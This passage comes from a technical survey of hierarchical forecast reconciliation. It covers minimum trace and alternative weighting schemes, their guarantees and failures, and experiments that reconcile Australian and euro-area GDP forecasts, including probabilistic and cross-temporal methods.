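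Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, compared the estimates on artificial data. The hierarchy had 36 bottom-level series in six groups, plus the six group sums and a total, and the shocks were positively correlated. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Wickramasuriya fitted the forecasting models and estimated $W$ from 100 observations, then forecast the next one. The changes in total squared error, compared with the base forecasts, were:

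| Weights | Over the 100 observations | Next observation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −18.0% | −4.3% |
| Diagonal | −48.9% | −14.0% |
| Full sample | −60.6% | −15.1% |
| Shrinkage | −55.7% | −17.3% |

The full-sample weights did best on the data used to estimate them, but shrinkage did best on new data. Equal weights require no estimation, yet they also did much worse on new data, so overfitted weights explain only part of the drop. With 300 observations, the full-sample weights improved to −19.5 percent.

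Ignoring the covariances has a cost of its own. A forecast error combines an unpredictable shock to the economy with the forecast's departure from the best possible prediction. The shocks add up across the hierarchy, because the outcomes do. If $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the shocks to the bottom-level series and $\Sigma$ that of the departures, then

$$W = S\Omega S' + \Sigma, \qquad WC' = \Sigma C', \qquad CWC' = C\Sigma C',$$

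since $CS = 0$. The shocks drop out of the formula. Wickramasuriya used this argument to prove that the 2011 regression and the 2019 method have the same solution, even though their authors had defined two different covariance matrices. Nobody can observe $\Sigma$, but a forecaster who knows $W$ does not need it.

Diagonal weights lose this cancellation. Suppose each of two regions receives independent shocks with a variance of 10, and the forecasts for the regions and the country also have independent departures with a variance of 1. The error variances are then 11 for each region and 21 for the country. The right adjustment splits the gap equally among the three forecasts, while diagonal weights make the country absorb 49 percent of it. The country's error variance is 20.74 with diagonal weights and 20.67 with the right ones, so the mistake makes little difference here. Even the right adjustment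 reduces the error variance only slightly, because no adjustment can remove unpredictable shocks.

Forecasters usually estimate $W$ from errors one period ahead and assume that all its entries grow in the same proportion at longer horizons. The common factor then cancels, and the weights stay fixed. These weights can be badly wrong at longer horizons. For a random walk with shocks of variance 1, the error variance is 1 one quarter ahead and 4 four quarters ahead. For pure noise with a variance of 4, it is 4 at both horizons. The random walk should therefore absorb a fifth of the gap between the two one quarter ahead and half of it four quarters ahead, but fixed weights give it a fifth at both horizons.

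### Guarantees for one outcome and guarantees on average

*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* reports that Wickramasuriya and colleagues proved that minimum trace forecasts perform at least as well as the base forecasts. Whether this is true depends on the measure of performance and on whether the forecaster knows $W$.

One guarantee holds for every possible outcome. The adjustment has the form $\hat{y} - \tilde{y} = WC'\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is again the vector of multipliers from the 1942 derivation. The adjusted forecasts and the outcomes both add up, so $C(\tilde{y} - y) = 0$ and

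$$(\hat{y} - \tilde{y})'W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - y) = \lambda'C(\tilde{y} - y) = 0.$$

The adjustment is therefore at right angles to the remaining error, if one measures distance with $W^{-1}$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

$$(\hat{y} - y)'W^{-1}(\hat{y} - y) = (\tilde{y} - y)'W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - y) + (\hat{y} - \tilde{y})'W^{-1}(\hat{y} - \tilde{y}).$$

The weighted squared error falls by the size of the adjustment, whatever happens. In the example it always falls by 25/9, or 2.78.

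Van Erven and Cugliari had already sought a guarantee of this kind in *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts* (2015). They proposed that forecasters first make the best forecasts they can without requiring them to add up, and then adjust them in a way that can only reduce the loss. They treated the adjustment as a game in which an opponent chooses the coherent outcome that makes the adjustment perform worst. They did not assume that the base forecasts are unbiased or that the error probabilities are known. In general the solution has no closed formula, and Wickramasuriya warns that the required optimisation can be difficult for large hierarchies.

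The geometric argument comes from Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast Reconciliation*. They showed that many reconciliation methods are projections, which move the base forecasts into the set of coherent forecasts and leave any forecasts already in that set unchanged. Ordinary least squares gives the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts in Euclidean distance, and minimum trace reconciliation gives the closest in the distance defined by $W^{-1}$.

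Each method's guarantee applies to its own measure of distance. Suppose the outcomes in the example are 95, 75 and 20, so that only the consumption forecast was wrong:

| | Total | Consumption | Investment | Sum of squared errors | Weighted by $W^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 95 | 75 | 20 | | |
| Base forecasts | 95 | 70 | 20 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Minimum trace | 92.78 | 70.56 | 22.22 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
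| Equal weights | 93.33 | 71.67 | 21.67 | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The minimum trace forecasts reduced the weighted error, as they always do, but raised the ordinary sum of squared errors by 19 percent and made two of the three forecasts less accurate. Equal weights always reduce the ordinary sum, by a third of the squared gap, but here they also made the same two forecasts less accurate. If $W$ is right, such an outcome is very rare, because with a gap of 5 the minimum trace adjustment raises the ordinary sum only if consumption exceeds its forecast by more than 3.6 times the typical error.

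The proof of the weighted guarantee also does not assume that $W$ describes the actual errors. A forecaster could invent any $W$ with a valid inverse and still be certain of reducing the loss it defines, so this certainty is no evidence that the weights are good.

If $W$ is right and the base forecasts are unbiased, a different guarantee holds on average. Wickramasuriya proved that the expected squared error of each series is then no larger with minimum trace reconciliation than with either equal weights or the base forecasts. In the example, the error variances are:

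| | Total | Consumption | Investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| Equal weights | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 6.00 |
| Minimum trace | 2.22 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 5.33 |

Equal weights reduce the sum but make consumption less accurate, while the minimum trace weights improve every series.

The guarantee for each series no longer holds when $W$ is estimated. In Wickramasuriya's simulation with 100 observations, all four sets of weights raised the squared error of the six group sums on new data, by amounts ranging from 0.9 percent with shrinkage to 6.3 percent with equal weights. Overall accuracy still improved because the total and the bottom-level series improved more than the groups worsened.

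### What past discrepancies leave out

The theory assumes that base forecasts are unbiased, meaning that nobody could predict their errors from the history of any series in the hierarchy. This assumption can fail because forecasters usually predict each series from its own past alone. If jobs in the south tend to follow jobs in the north a quarter later, for example, recent growth in the north will predict the error in the southern forecast.

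Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya argue in *Hierarchical forecasting* that minimum trace reconciliation cannot use information such as a record showing that a high forecast for the north goes with an underestimate for the south. They show that, with a full-sample $W$, the method amounts to a regression of past bottom-level forecast errors on past discrepancies. The forecaster multiplies today's discrepancies by the estimated coefficients and adds the result to the bottom-level forecasts. If the base forecasts already add up, the discrepancies are zero and the forecasts stay the same, however clear the past pattern is.

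Weale's 1989 method for the national accounts also relied on past discrepancies because compilers had no other information to use, whereas forecasters can relate their errors to anything they knew when they made the forecasts.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose regressing the outcome of each series on the base forecasts of all the series, a method they call information combination. As with the household spending equations, the resulting forecasts add up because every equation has the same explanatory variables and the outcomes add up. The method does not require $PS = I$, so it can change forecasts that are already coherent.

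They tested the idea on two artificial series driven by one hidden factor, together with their total. The sums of the average squared errors over 10,000 forecasts were:

| | Each forecast uses its own series' past | One forecaster knows the factor's next value |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Equal weights | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| Minimum trace | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

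When each forecast used only its own series' past, information combination cut the error by 1.3 percent and minimum trace reconciliation cut it by 0.4 percent. The second case is closer to a finance ministry that knows its own spending plans. The theoretical minimum in that case is 4, and minimum trace reconciliation achieved about nine-tenths of the possible gain. The discrepancy was informative because the well-informed forecast was inconsistent with the other two. The critique is right in principle, but in the second case, where the information mattered more, discrepancies alone carried most of what was useful.

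The results on real data were less kind to the standard method. Nguyen and colleagues used 112 monthly series on Australian tourism, with the country divided into states, zones and regions. They fitted ARIMA models, starting with 120 months of data, and forecast up to a year ahead. The changes in squared error compared with the base forecasts, over all twelve horizons, were:

| | Australia | States | Zones | Regions | All series |
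|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1% | +22.5% | +4.0% | 0.0% | +34.2% |
| Equal weights | +0.7% | −4.5% | −6.8% | −4.8% | −2.4% |
| Diagonal weights | +28.2% | +5.9% | −4.2% | −4.0% | +13.7% |
| Minimum trace with shrinkage | +16.1% | +0.4% | −7.2% | −5.7% | +6.0% |
| Information combination | −6.3% | −11.5% | −15.1% | −14.1% | −9.9% |

Reconciling with minimum trace or diagonal weights made the forecasts less accurate overall than leaving them incoherent. Equal weights, which use no evidence about reliability, did better than both. The bottom-up results suggest that the estimated weights did worse because they moved the national forecast too far towards the regional forecasts. The regional forecasts predicted the national total poorly, perhaps because their errors accumulated in the same direction.

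The figures for information combination are for whichever of its six versions performed best on these data. The other five also beat minimum trace reconciliation, but their overall gains ranged from 1.1 to 7.8 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the ARIMA models with exponential smoothing, no version was consistently best, so a forecaster could not have known in advance which one to use.

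All six versions also rely on a penalty that pulls the regression coefficients towards zero. Each equation has 112 coefficients and little more than 112 observations to estimate them from, and without the penalty the squared error rose by 341 percent. Wickramasuriya had found the same weakness in 2021. In theory, dropping the condition $PS = I$ can only lower the expected error. In the simulation with 43 series, dropping it cut the squared error by 87.5 percent over the 100 observations used for estimation but raised it by 9.2 percent on the next observation.

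Panagiotelis and colleagues also argued against dropping the condition. An adjustment that violates it is no longer a projection, so the forecaster loses the guarantee for every outcome. They preferred to correct the bias in the base forecasts first and then project. They found that reconciliation could limit the damage when the bias correction was mistaken.

### Bad forecasts and uncertain weights

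Even a projection can spread the error in one bad forecast through the whole hierarchy. In *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya observe that reconciliation most improves the series whose base forecasts were poor, but makes some others worse. They propose ignoring the poor base forecasts and using the identities to calculate coherent forecasts for those series from the remaining base forecasts.

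Another approach keeps every forecast but limits the influence of outliers. Least squares penalizes the square of each adjustment, so it tends to make many small changes rather than one large one. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the forecaster replace the square with another penalty, such as the absolute size of each adjustment. The method covers a class of such penalties, some of which earlier work had treated separately.

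Suppose GDP has a forecast of 110, while the spending components have forecasts of 60 and 40 and the income components 55 and 45. GDP exceeds both sums by 10. With equal weights, least squares lowers GDP by 5 and raises all four components by 2.5. Minimising the sum of absolute adjustments instead lowers GDP to 100 and leaves the components alone, because this takes a total adjustment of 10, whereas raising both sums to 110 would take 20. Changing only GDP is sensible if its forecast contains a large mistake, but wrong if the component forecasts all missed the same upturn.

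In simulations by Wang and colleagues, absolute adjustments with equal weights gave good results at medium and long horizons, and sometimes the best. These adjustments may suit forecasters who doubt that $W$ keeps the same proportions at every horizon.

In *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026) address the uncertainty about $W$ by allowing each entry of $W^{-1}$ to lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. They then look for the $P$ that minimizes the largest weighted squared error that entries within these limits can produce on past data. On five real datasets, they report more accurate forecasts than those from existing methods.

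The gain may owe more to fitting $P$ directly to past outcomes than to the protection against a bad $W$. In their formulation, every bottom-level series is a combination of the same base forecasts, so ordinary least squares, applied to each series separately, gives the lowest weighted error over past data for every choice of weights, including the most damaging one. Unless some further condition restricts $P$, preparing for the worst case therefore gives the same $P$ as an ordinary regression on all the base forecasts.

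### Reconciliation as forecast combination

A manager may accept that store forecasts must add up but still ask why forecasts for unrelated products changed the forecast for bottled water in one shop. Li, Chen and colleagues raise this question in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* and answer that the adjusted forecast is an average of several forecasts of the same quantity.

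The spending example has two forecasts of consumption, the direct forecast of 70 and the 75 left after subtracting the investment forecast of 20 from the total forecast of 95. It also has two forecasts of investment, the direct 20 and 95 − 70 = 25. Weighting each pair by the inverse of their variances, as before, gives 70.56 for consumption and 22.22 for investment, which add up to a total of 92.78. These are the minimum trace forecasts, calculated without either matrix formula.

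Li and colleagues proved that this works for any hierarchy. In the employment tree, northern manufacturing has a direct forecast. The forecaster can also subtract northern services from the north, or subtract the other three bottom-level series from the country. Subtracting the south and northern services from the country gives a fourth candidate. These candidates share some of the same base forecasts, so their errors are correlated. If $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the candidates' errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the best weights are

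$$w = \frac{\Gamma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Gamma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

a formula that John Bates and Clive Granger made popular in 1969 for combining rival forecasts of one series. The forecaster can find the weights for each bottom-level series separately and need not consider how its candidates' errors relate to those of other series. The weights can be negative, however, so the result is not always an average that a manager would recognise.

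Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping had already taken a step in this direction in 2021. They paired the bottom level of a hierarchy with one higher level at a time and adjusted the bottom-level forecasts to agree with it, leaving the higher-level forecasts unchanged. In the example, holding the total at 95 and dividing the gap in proportion to the variances gives 71 and 24. Bottom-up forecasting leaves 70 and 20. Averaging the two results gives 70.5 and 22, for a total of 92.5, which is close to the minimum trace result. In a 2024 thesis, Girolimetto developed a version in which the higher-level forecasts may also change.

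If reconciliation is a form of combination, the forecaster can also include more than one base forecast of each series. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, built such a method on the work of Stone and his colleagues and of Byron. Stack the forecasts from all the forecasters in $\hat{y}$, and let $K$ be a matrix that repeats each true value once for every forecaster who predicted it. The coherent combination solves

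$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \ (\hat{y} - K\tilde{y})'W^{-1}(\hat{y} - K\tilde{y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\tilde{y} = 0.$$

With one forecaster, $K$ is the identity matrix and the problem reduces to Stone's 1942 reconciliation problem. If there is instead only one series and no constraint, it reduces to Bates and Granger's forecast combination problem.

Suppose another forecaster predicts consumption of 73, with an error variance of 2. If all the errors are independent, the best combination of 70 and 73 is 71, with a variance of 0.67. The gap is then 95 − 71 − 20 = 4, and removing it gives 71.31 for consumption, 21.85 for investment and 93.15 for the total. Combining and reconciling in one joint calculation gives the same numbers. The joint calculation does better than combining first and reconciling afterwards when errors are correlated across both forecasters and series, as when a forecaster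 who is too optimistic about consumption is also too optimistic about investment.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo tested the method on simulated data and on daily electricity generation in Australia. It was more accurate than simple averages, minimum trace reconciliation of a single forecaster's numbers, and combining and reconciling in separate steps. A year of daily data provides hundreds of errors for each series, but economic forecasters have far fewer. If five forecasters each predicted the 95 Australian GDP series, they would produce 475 forecasts each quarter, and their $W$ would contain 113,050 distinct variances and covariances.

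## 2019 to 2026: experiments with GDP forecasts

In *Hierarchical Forecasting*, Athanasopoulos, Gamakumara and colleagues (2019) reconciled forecasts of 95 Australian series, made up of GDP and its components, and reported that this improved accuracy overall. Their experiment brought hierarchical methods back to the national accounts, for which Stone and his colleagues had devised the original formula. Researchers at the University of Padua then joined the income and spending sides of the Australian accounts and ran a larger experiment on the euro area.

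### Two forecasts of Australian GDP

The Australian series are quarterly, at current prices, and start in the last quarter of 1984. GDP is at the top of two trees. The income tree has 15 series below GDP, such as wages and company profits, and the spending tree has 79, including items as detailed as cigarettes and farm inventories. Each tree includes a statistical discrepancy, a measurement gap that Australia's statisticians publish as a separate item so that the accounts add up. Forecasters have to predict this discrepancy along with the other series.

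Athanasopoulos and colleagues used software to choose an ARIMA model for each series. They fitted the models to the first 40 quarters, forecast the next four, added the next quarter's data and repeated the process, which gave 94 forecast origins. The last one-quarter-ahead forecast was for the first quarter of 2018. They reconciled the forecasts for the two trees separately, using equal, diagonal and shrinkage weights.

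This left them with two forecasts of GDP for every quarter. The five figures from the earlier balancing example can serve as base forecasts to show why. They are 100 for GDP, 62 for consumption, 40 for other spending, 60 for wages and 35 for profits, and their errors are independent, with variances of 4, 4, 8, 2 and 6. The spending forecasts exceed the GDP forecast by 2, so reconciling the spending side alone raises the GDP forecast by 2 × 4/16, to 100.5. The income forecasts fall short of it by 5, so reconciling the income side alone lowers the GDP forecast by 5 × 4/12, to 98.33.

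Averaging the two results gives a GDP forecast of 99.42, which no longer equals the sum of either the spending or the income components. The average also counts the direct forecast of GDP twice. The three forecasts to combine are the direct forecast of 100, the spending sum of 102 and the income sum of 95, with variances of 4, 12 and 8. Weighting them by the inverse of their variances gives 99, with an error variance of 2.18, compared with 2.42 for the simple average.

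### One constraint matrix for both sides

Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides*, imposed all the Australian constraints together. Compilers had long balanced past income against past spending in this way, but Bisaglia and colleagues knew of no earlier application to separate forecasting hierarchies that share only their top series. They put the 95 series in the order of GDP, 5 income subtotals, 10 detailed income items, 26 spending subtotals and 53 detailed spending items. The constraint matrix is then

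$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -\mathbf{1}_{10}' & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -\mathbf{1}_{53}' \\ 0 & I_5 & -A_I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & I_{26} & -A_E \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row requires GDP to equal the sum of the 10 income items, and the second requires it to equal the sum of the 53 spending items. The third block defines the 5 income subtotals, using a table of zeros and ones, $A_I$, to show which items belong to each. The last block does the same for the 26 spending subtotals. There are 1 + 1 + 5 + 26 = 33 constraints, which leaves 62 free values.

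GDP is the only series that appears in both the income and the spending constraints. With diagonal weights, a discrepancy on the spending side can therefore change a wage forecast only by changing GDP. If $W$ includes covariances, the discrepancy can also affect the wage forecast through correlated errors, because the errors in income and spending series, such as company profits and inventories, may be correlated.

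Bisaglia and colleagues kept the original base forecasts, so any difference in accuracy came from the reconciliation. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, later published detailed figures for the same experiment. The changes in the squared error of the GDP forecast, compared with the base forecast, were:

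| Weights | Constraints imposed | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Income | −1.1% | −5.7% | −7.8% | −9.3% |
| Diagonal | Spending | −0.1% | −3.9% | −9.2% | −11.8% |
| Diagonal | Both | −1.1% | −6.2% | −10.9% | −13.2% |
| Shrinkage | Income | −5.4% | −6.1% | −4.6% | −7.0% |
| Shrinkage | Spending | −2.5% | −1.7% | −6.2% | −8.3% |
| Shrinkage | Both | −4.8% | −4.8% | −8.2% | −10.8% |

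Imposing both sets of constraints gave the best GDP forecasts three and four quarters ahead. One and two quarters ahead, the income constraints alone did slightly better with shrinkage weights. Bisaglia and colleagues wrote that the joint GDP forecast always improved more than the spending-side forecast. The later figures show one exception, with equal weights four quarters ahead, where the joint forecast improved by 7.9 percent and the spending-side forecast by 8.0 percent.

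With shrinkage weights, joining the trees slightly increased the gain for the spending series at every horizon, but its effect on the income series was mixed. Their gain fell from 10.6 to 8.9 percent one quarter ahead and rose from 5.5 to 6.1 percent four quarters ahead. Joining the trees can reduce gains because the forecasters had to estimate $W$, which has 4,560 distinct entries for 95 series, from only 40 quarters of data at the first forecast origin.

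Bisaglia and colleagues separated the results by level and found losses in accuracy only for forecasts of bottom-level series two to four quarters ahead with equal weights. Shrinkage weights were the most accurate in most cases.

These averages can hide losses of accuracy in small series, because they pool squared errors measured in dollars. If two series have the same percentage error and one is 100 times as large, the larger one counts 10,000 times as much. But Girolimetto and Di Fonzo reached the same conclusions with a measure that scales each series' errors.

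### Nineteen countries and three sides of GDP

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo then applied the method to the euro area, using quarterly accounts at current prices from 2000 to 2019. The accounts covered income, spending and output for 19 countries and for the euro area as a whole. Each of the 20 sets had up to 36 series, and the full system had 361 equations.

Some of these equations were redundant. If income equals spending in every country, and each euro-area item is the sum of the national ones, then income must equal spending in the euro area too. Stone's formula does not work until the forecaster removes the separate equation requiring this. In a small system, the forecaster can find and delete such equations by hand, but this is difficult with hundreds of them.

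Girolimetto and Di Fonzo used a standard tool of linear algebra, the QR decomposition. After reordering the series where necessary, it writes the constraint matrix as

$$C = QR, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} R_c & R_u \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $Q$ are at right angles to one another and have length one, so $Q$ always has an inverse. The condition $Cy = 0$ is therefore equivalent to $Ry = 0$. Each redundant equation produces a row of zeros in $R$, which the computer deletes. The matrix $R_c$ is triangular and has an inverse, so the remaining rows give

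$$R_c y_c + R_u y_u = 0, \qquad y_c = -R_c^{-1}R_u y_u.$$

Here $y_u$ holds the free series and $y_c$ the constrained ones, which follow from them.

For example, suppose the equations are GDP = consumption + other spending, GDP = wages + profits, and consumption + other spending = wages + profits. The third follows from the first two, so one row of $R$ is zero. The computer could then treat other spending, wages and profits as free, and calculate GDP as wages + profits and consumption as wages + profits − other spending.

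Before the decomposition, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo removed series that were always zero. Most of these were statistical discrepancies, because 14 of the 19 countries publish none, and only Ireland publishes one on all three sides. The decomposition then produced 311 free series and 358 constrained ones.

They fitted ARIMA models to the first ten years of data and then added a quarter at a time. This gave 40 forecasts one quarter ahead, falling to 37 four quarters ahead. The changes in squared error over all four horizons were:

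| | Equal weights | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −14.0% | −41.1% | −21.6% |
| Spending side | −15.8% | −31.0% | −28.3% |
| Income side | +2.2% | −27.3% | −9.2% |
| Output side | −0.3% | −35.0% | −15.0% |
| All euro-area series | −17.6% | −37.1% | −31.6% |
| Germany | −15.0% | −20.6% | −25.0% |
| Italy | −9.8% | −12.6% | −24.0% |
| Malta | Over +30% | −5.4% | +9.9% |
| Greece | Over +30% | −1.5% | Over +30% |

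Equal weights raised the squared error by more than 30 percent in 12 of the 19 countries, all of them smaller economies. With equal weights, a discrepancy of a billion euros can move Malta's series by as much as Germany's. The forecast of the euro-area total still improved, so a forecaster who checked only the total would have missed the larger errors in these countries.

Diagonal weights reduced the error in every country. Shrinkage weights did better than diagonal ones in Germany, Italy and several smaller countries but raised the error in five, including Greece and Malta. A full $W$ for 669 series has 224,115 distinct entries, and the forecasters never had more than 79 quarters of data to estimate it from. Shrinkage had done best in Wickramasuriya's simulation, but with only 43 series and 100 observations.

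The gains were much larger than those for Australia. One reason may be that the euro-area total can draw on forecasts from 19 countries and three sides of the accounts. Another may be that the first models were fitted to a decade that ended with the financial crisis, which could have made the base forecasts unusually poor. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

An earlier study, Marcus Cobb's *Joint forecast combination of macroeconomic aggregates and their components* (2017), found smaller benefits. Cobb combined several forecasts of French, German and British GDP with forecasts of the components, and required the results to add up. The GDP forecasts were about as accurate as those from ordinary forecast combination, and the component forecasts were at least as good as those from the best single models.

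### Reconciling whole distributions

A central bank may want to know the chance of a recession as well as the most likely growth rate, which requires a probability distribution for each series. For these forecasts to be coherent, every possible outcome in the joint distribution must satisfy the identities, but the percentiles need not add up. For example, if the errors in consumption and investment are independent, there is less than a 10 percent chance that their sum will exceed the sum of their 90th percentiles, because both are seldom high together.

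Girolimetto and Di Fonzo produced such distributions in two ways. The first assumes normally distributed errors. The reconciled distribution is then also normal, with mean $\tilde{y}$ and the covariance matrix derived earlier for the 1942 formula. In the spending example, the 90 percent interval for the total runs from 91.7 to 98.3 before reconciliation and from 90.3 to 95.2 afterwards.

The second way uses simulation and does not assume a normal distribution:

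1. Fit a model to each series and store its past one-quarter-ahead errors.
2. Pick a run of consecutive past quarters at random and take the errors of all the series from those quarters. This preserves the tendency of the errors to move together.
3. Feed these errors into the models to simulate a future path for every series.
4. Reconcile the simulated values in each future quarter with the usual formula.
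5. Repeat many times.

One simulation might give 97 for the total, 69 for consumption and 24 for investment. Reconciliation changes these to 95.22, 69.44 and 25.78. Together, the adjusted simulations are a sample from the reconciled distribution.

To score the distribution for one series, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo used a measure usually called the continuous ranked probability score. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and $z$ is the outcome, the score is

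$$E|X - z| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|.$$

A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to 98 and 102, and another gives equal chances to 90 and 110. If the outcome is 100, their scores are 2 − 1 = 1 and 10 − 5 = 5, so the narrower forecast scores better. If the outcome is 110, the scores are 9 and 5, so the wider forecast scores better. A forecaster who names one number with certainty gets a score equal to the absolute error. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo scored many series together using the energy score, which replaces the absolute differences with distances between whole lists of numbers.

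For Australian GDP, with the income and spending constraints imposed together, the scores changed as follows compared with the base forecasts:

| Method | Weights | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Equal | −1.1% | −2.8% | −2.0% | −2.8% |
| Simulation | Diagonal | +0.8% | −1.1% | −0.3% | −0.8% |
| Simulation | Shrinkage | +0.2% | +1.3% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
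| Normal | Equal | +0.6% | −1.3% | −0.9% | −1.9% |
| Normal | Diagonal | +3.5% | +0.3% | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| Normal | Shrinkage | +2.9% | +3.0% | +2.8% | +2.1% |

Shrinkage weights cut the squared error of the single-number forecast for GDP by 5 to 11 percent but made the forecast distribution worse at every horizon. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo concluded that reconciliation improved the forecasts of GDP and its components. That is true of the single-number forecasts, and the energy scores for each side of the accounts mostly improved too, but the results for the distribution of GDP do not support the conclusion.

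One possible explanation is that the distributions are overconfident. A model's errors on the data used to fit it are usually smaller than its errors on new data, so the base distributions may already be too narrow, and reconciliation with an estimated $W$ narrows them further. In 2025, *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* tested a Bayesian method that treats $W$ itself as uncertain. The method's single-number forecasts were about as accurate as those from the standard method, but its distributions were consistently better. The difference between the two scores may also contribute, because squared error gives great weight to a few large misses. Reconciliation could reduce squared error by correcting those misses while making forecasts for ordinary quarters slightly worse.

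The euro-area distributions improved much more. With diagonal weights, the score for GDP fell by 25.8 percent in the simulations and 20.8 percent under the normal assumption. For GDP one quarter ahead, the simulated distributions improved in every country except Greece and Portugal, where the scores rose by 3.3 and 4.9 percent.

### Quarters that must also sum to years

A forecaster can also build separate models for quarterly, half-yearly and annual data. An annual model may follow the trend better because quarterly noise partly cancels out, while a quarterly model can reflect recent events. The quarterly forecasts must then sum to the half-yearly and annual ones, and the forecasts must also add up across the accounts, a combined requirement known as cross-temporal coherence.

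In 2020, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto tried this on the same 95 Australian series. For each year, every series has four quarterly forecasts, two half-yearly ones and one annual one, which makes 665 forecasts in total. The 33 accounting identities apply in each of the seven periods, which gives 231 constraints. Each series also has three constraints over time, because each pair of quarters must sum to a half-year and the two half-years must sum to the year, which adds 285 more. But 3 × 33 = 99 of these constraints are redundant, because if the quarterly figures satisfy the identities and sum to the longer periods, the half-yearly and annual figures satisfy the identities automatically. That leaves 417 constraints.

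One calculation can impose all 417 constraints, but the covariance matrix for 665 forecasts has 221,445 distinct entries, so forecasters must simplify the matrix heavily. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto derived the joint solution and also proposed an iterative one, which reconciles the forecasts across the accounts, then over time, and repeats both steps until the forecasts converge. They compared these methods with reconciling only across accounts or only over time.

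An annual GDP forecast could improve the quarterly forecasts of both GDP and its components. Suppose the quarterly GDP forecasts sum to 400 with an error variance of 30, and an annual model forecasts 406 with an independent error whose variance is 15. The combined forecast for the year is 404. The quarterly GDP forecasts then rise by 4 in total, and the forecasts of consumption and wages rise by part of that amount so that the accounting identities still hold. In practice the errors will not be independent, because both models use the same history, so the annual model adds less information than this calculation assumes.

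### Which levels improve

Reconciliation did better in the GDP experiments than in some tests on other data. In the tourism study by Nguyen and colleagues, minimum trace reconciliation made the national forecast worse with both exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. Exponential smoothing gave better base forecasts, but reconciling them with shrinkage weights still raised the national squared error by 10.4 percent and the error for states by 2.3 percent, while reducing the error for the smaller zones by 3.2 percent. Equal weights avoided the national loss of accuracy in that study but did the most harm in the euro area, so a forecaster cannot choose weights for one set of accounts from results on other data.

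A large retail test also produced mixed results. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, used daily sales from ten Walmart stores. The hierarchy had 42,840 series on twelve levels, of which 30,490 were individual products in individual stores. They made base forecasts for 28 days with exponential smoothing and with LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. To compare series of different sizes, they divided each series' average absolute error by the average past error of a simple benchmark forecast. The results were:

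| | All series: exponential smoothing | All series: LightGBM | Total sales: exponential smoothing | Total sales: LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1.031 | 1.476 | 0.653 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 1.653 | 0.677 | 1.723 |
| Diagonal weights | 1.033 | 1.321 | 0.672 | 0.605 |

Sprangers and colleagues concluded that reconciliation moved error between levels without consistently reducing it. The clearest case was bottom-up forecasting with LightGBM, which improved the forecast of total sales but raised the error for store departments from 1.149 to 5.694 because it carried the errors in the product forecasts upwards.

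Diagonal weights improved the LightGBM forecasts at every level that Sprangers and colleagues reported. They changed the exponential smoothing forecasts very little, and made the one for total sales slightly worse. The difference probably arose because LightGBM's forecast of total sales was poor and could be corrected using the other forecasts, while the exponential smoothing forecasts needed little correction.

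This evidence is weaker than that from the GDP experiments, because it covers only one 28-day period and untuned models. Sprangers and colleagues also work for the company that makes the software they tested, though they published the unfavourable results. Daily sales of single products are often zero, which is rarely true of a component of GDP.

### Better models and stranger years

*Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) extends reconciliation to labour-market series in which the unemployment rate must equal the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. State rates do not add up to the national rate. For example, if one of a country's two states has 5 unemployed people in a labour force of 100 and the other has 30 in a labour force of 300, their rates are 5 and 10 percent, and the national rate is 8.75 percent. Reconciliation with diagonal or shrinkage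 weights made the forecasts significantly more accurate than the base forecasts for most series, especially the national unemployment rate and the larger states.

*Does it add up?* (Blagov and Krause, 2026) builds reconciliation into a Bayesian vector autoregression that combines data of different frequencies, instead of adjusting the forecasts afterwards. It also reconciles impulse responses, which are estimates of how each series reacts over time to a shock such as a rise in interest rates. If such a rise lowers GDP by 10, its effects on the components of GDP should sum to −10.

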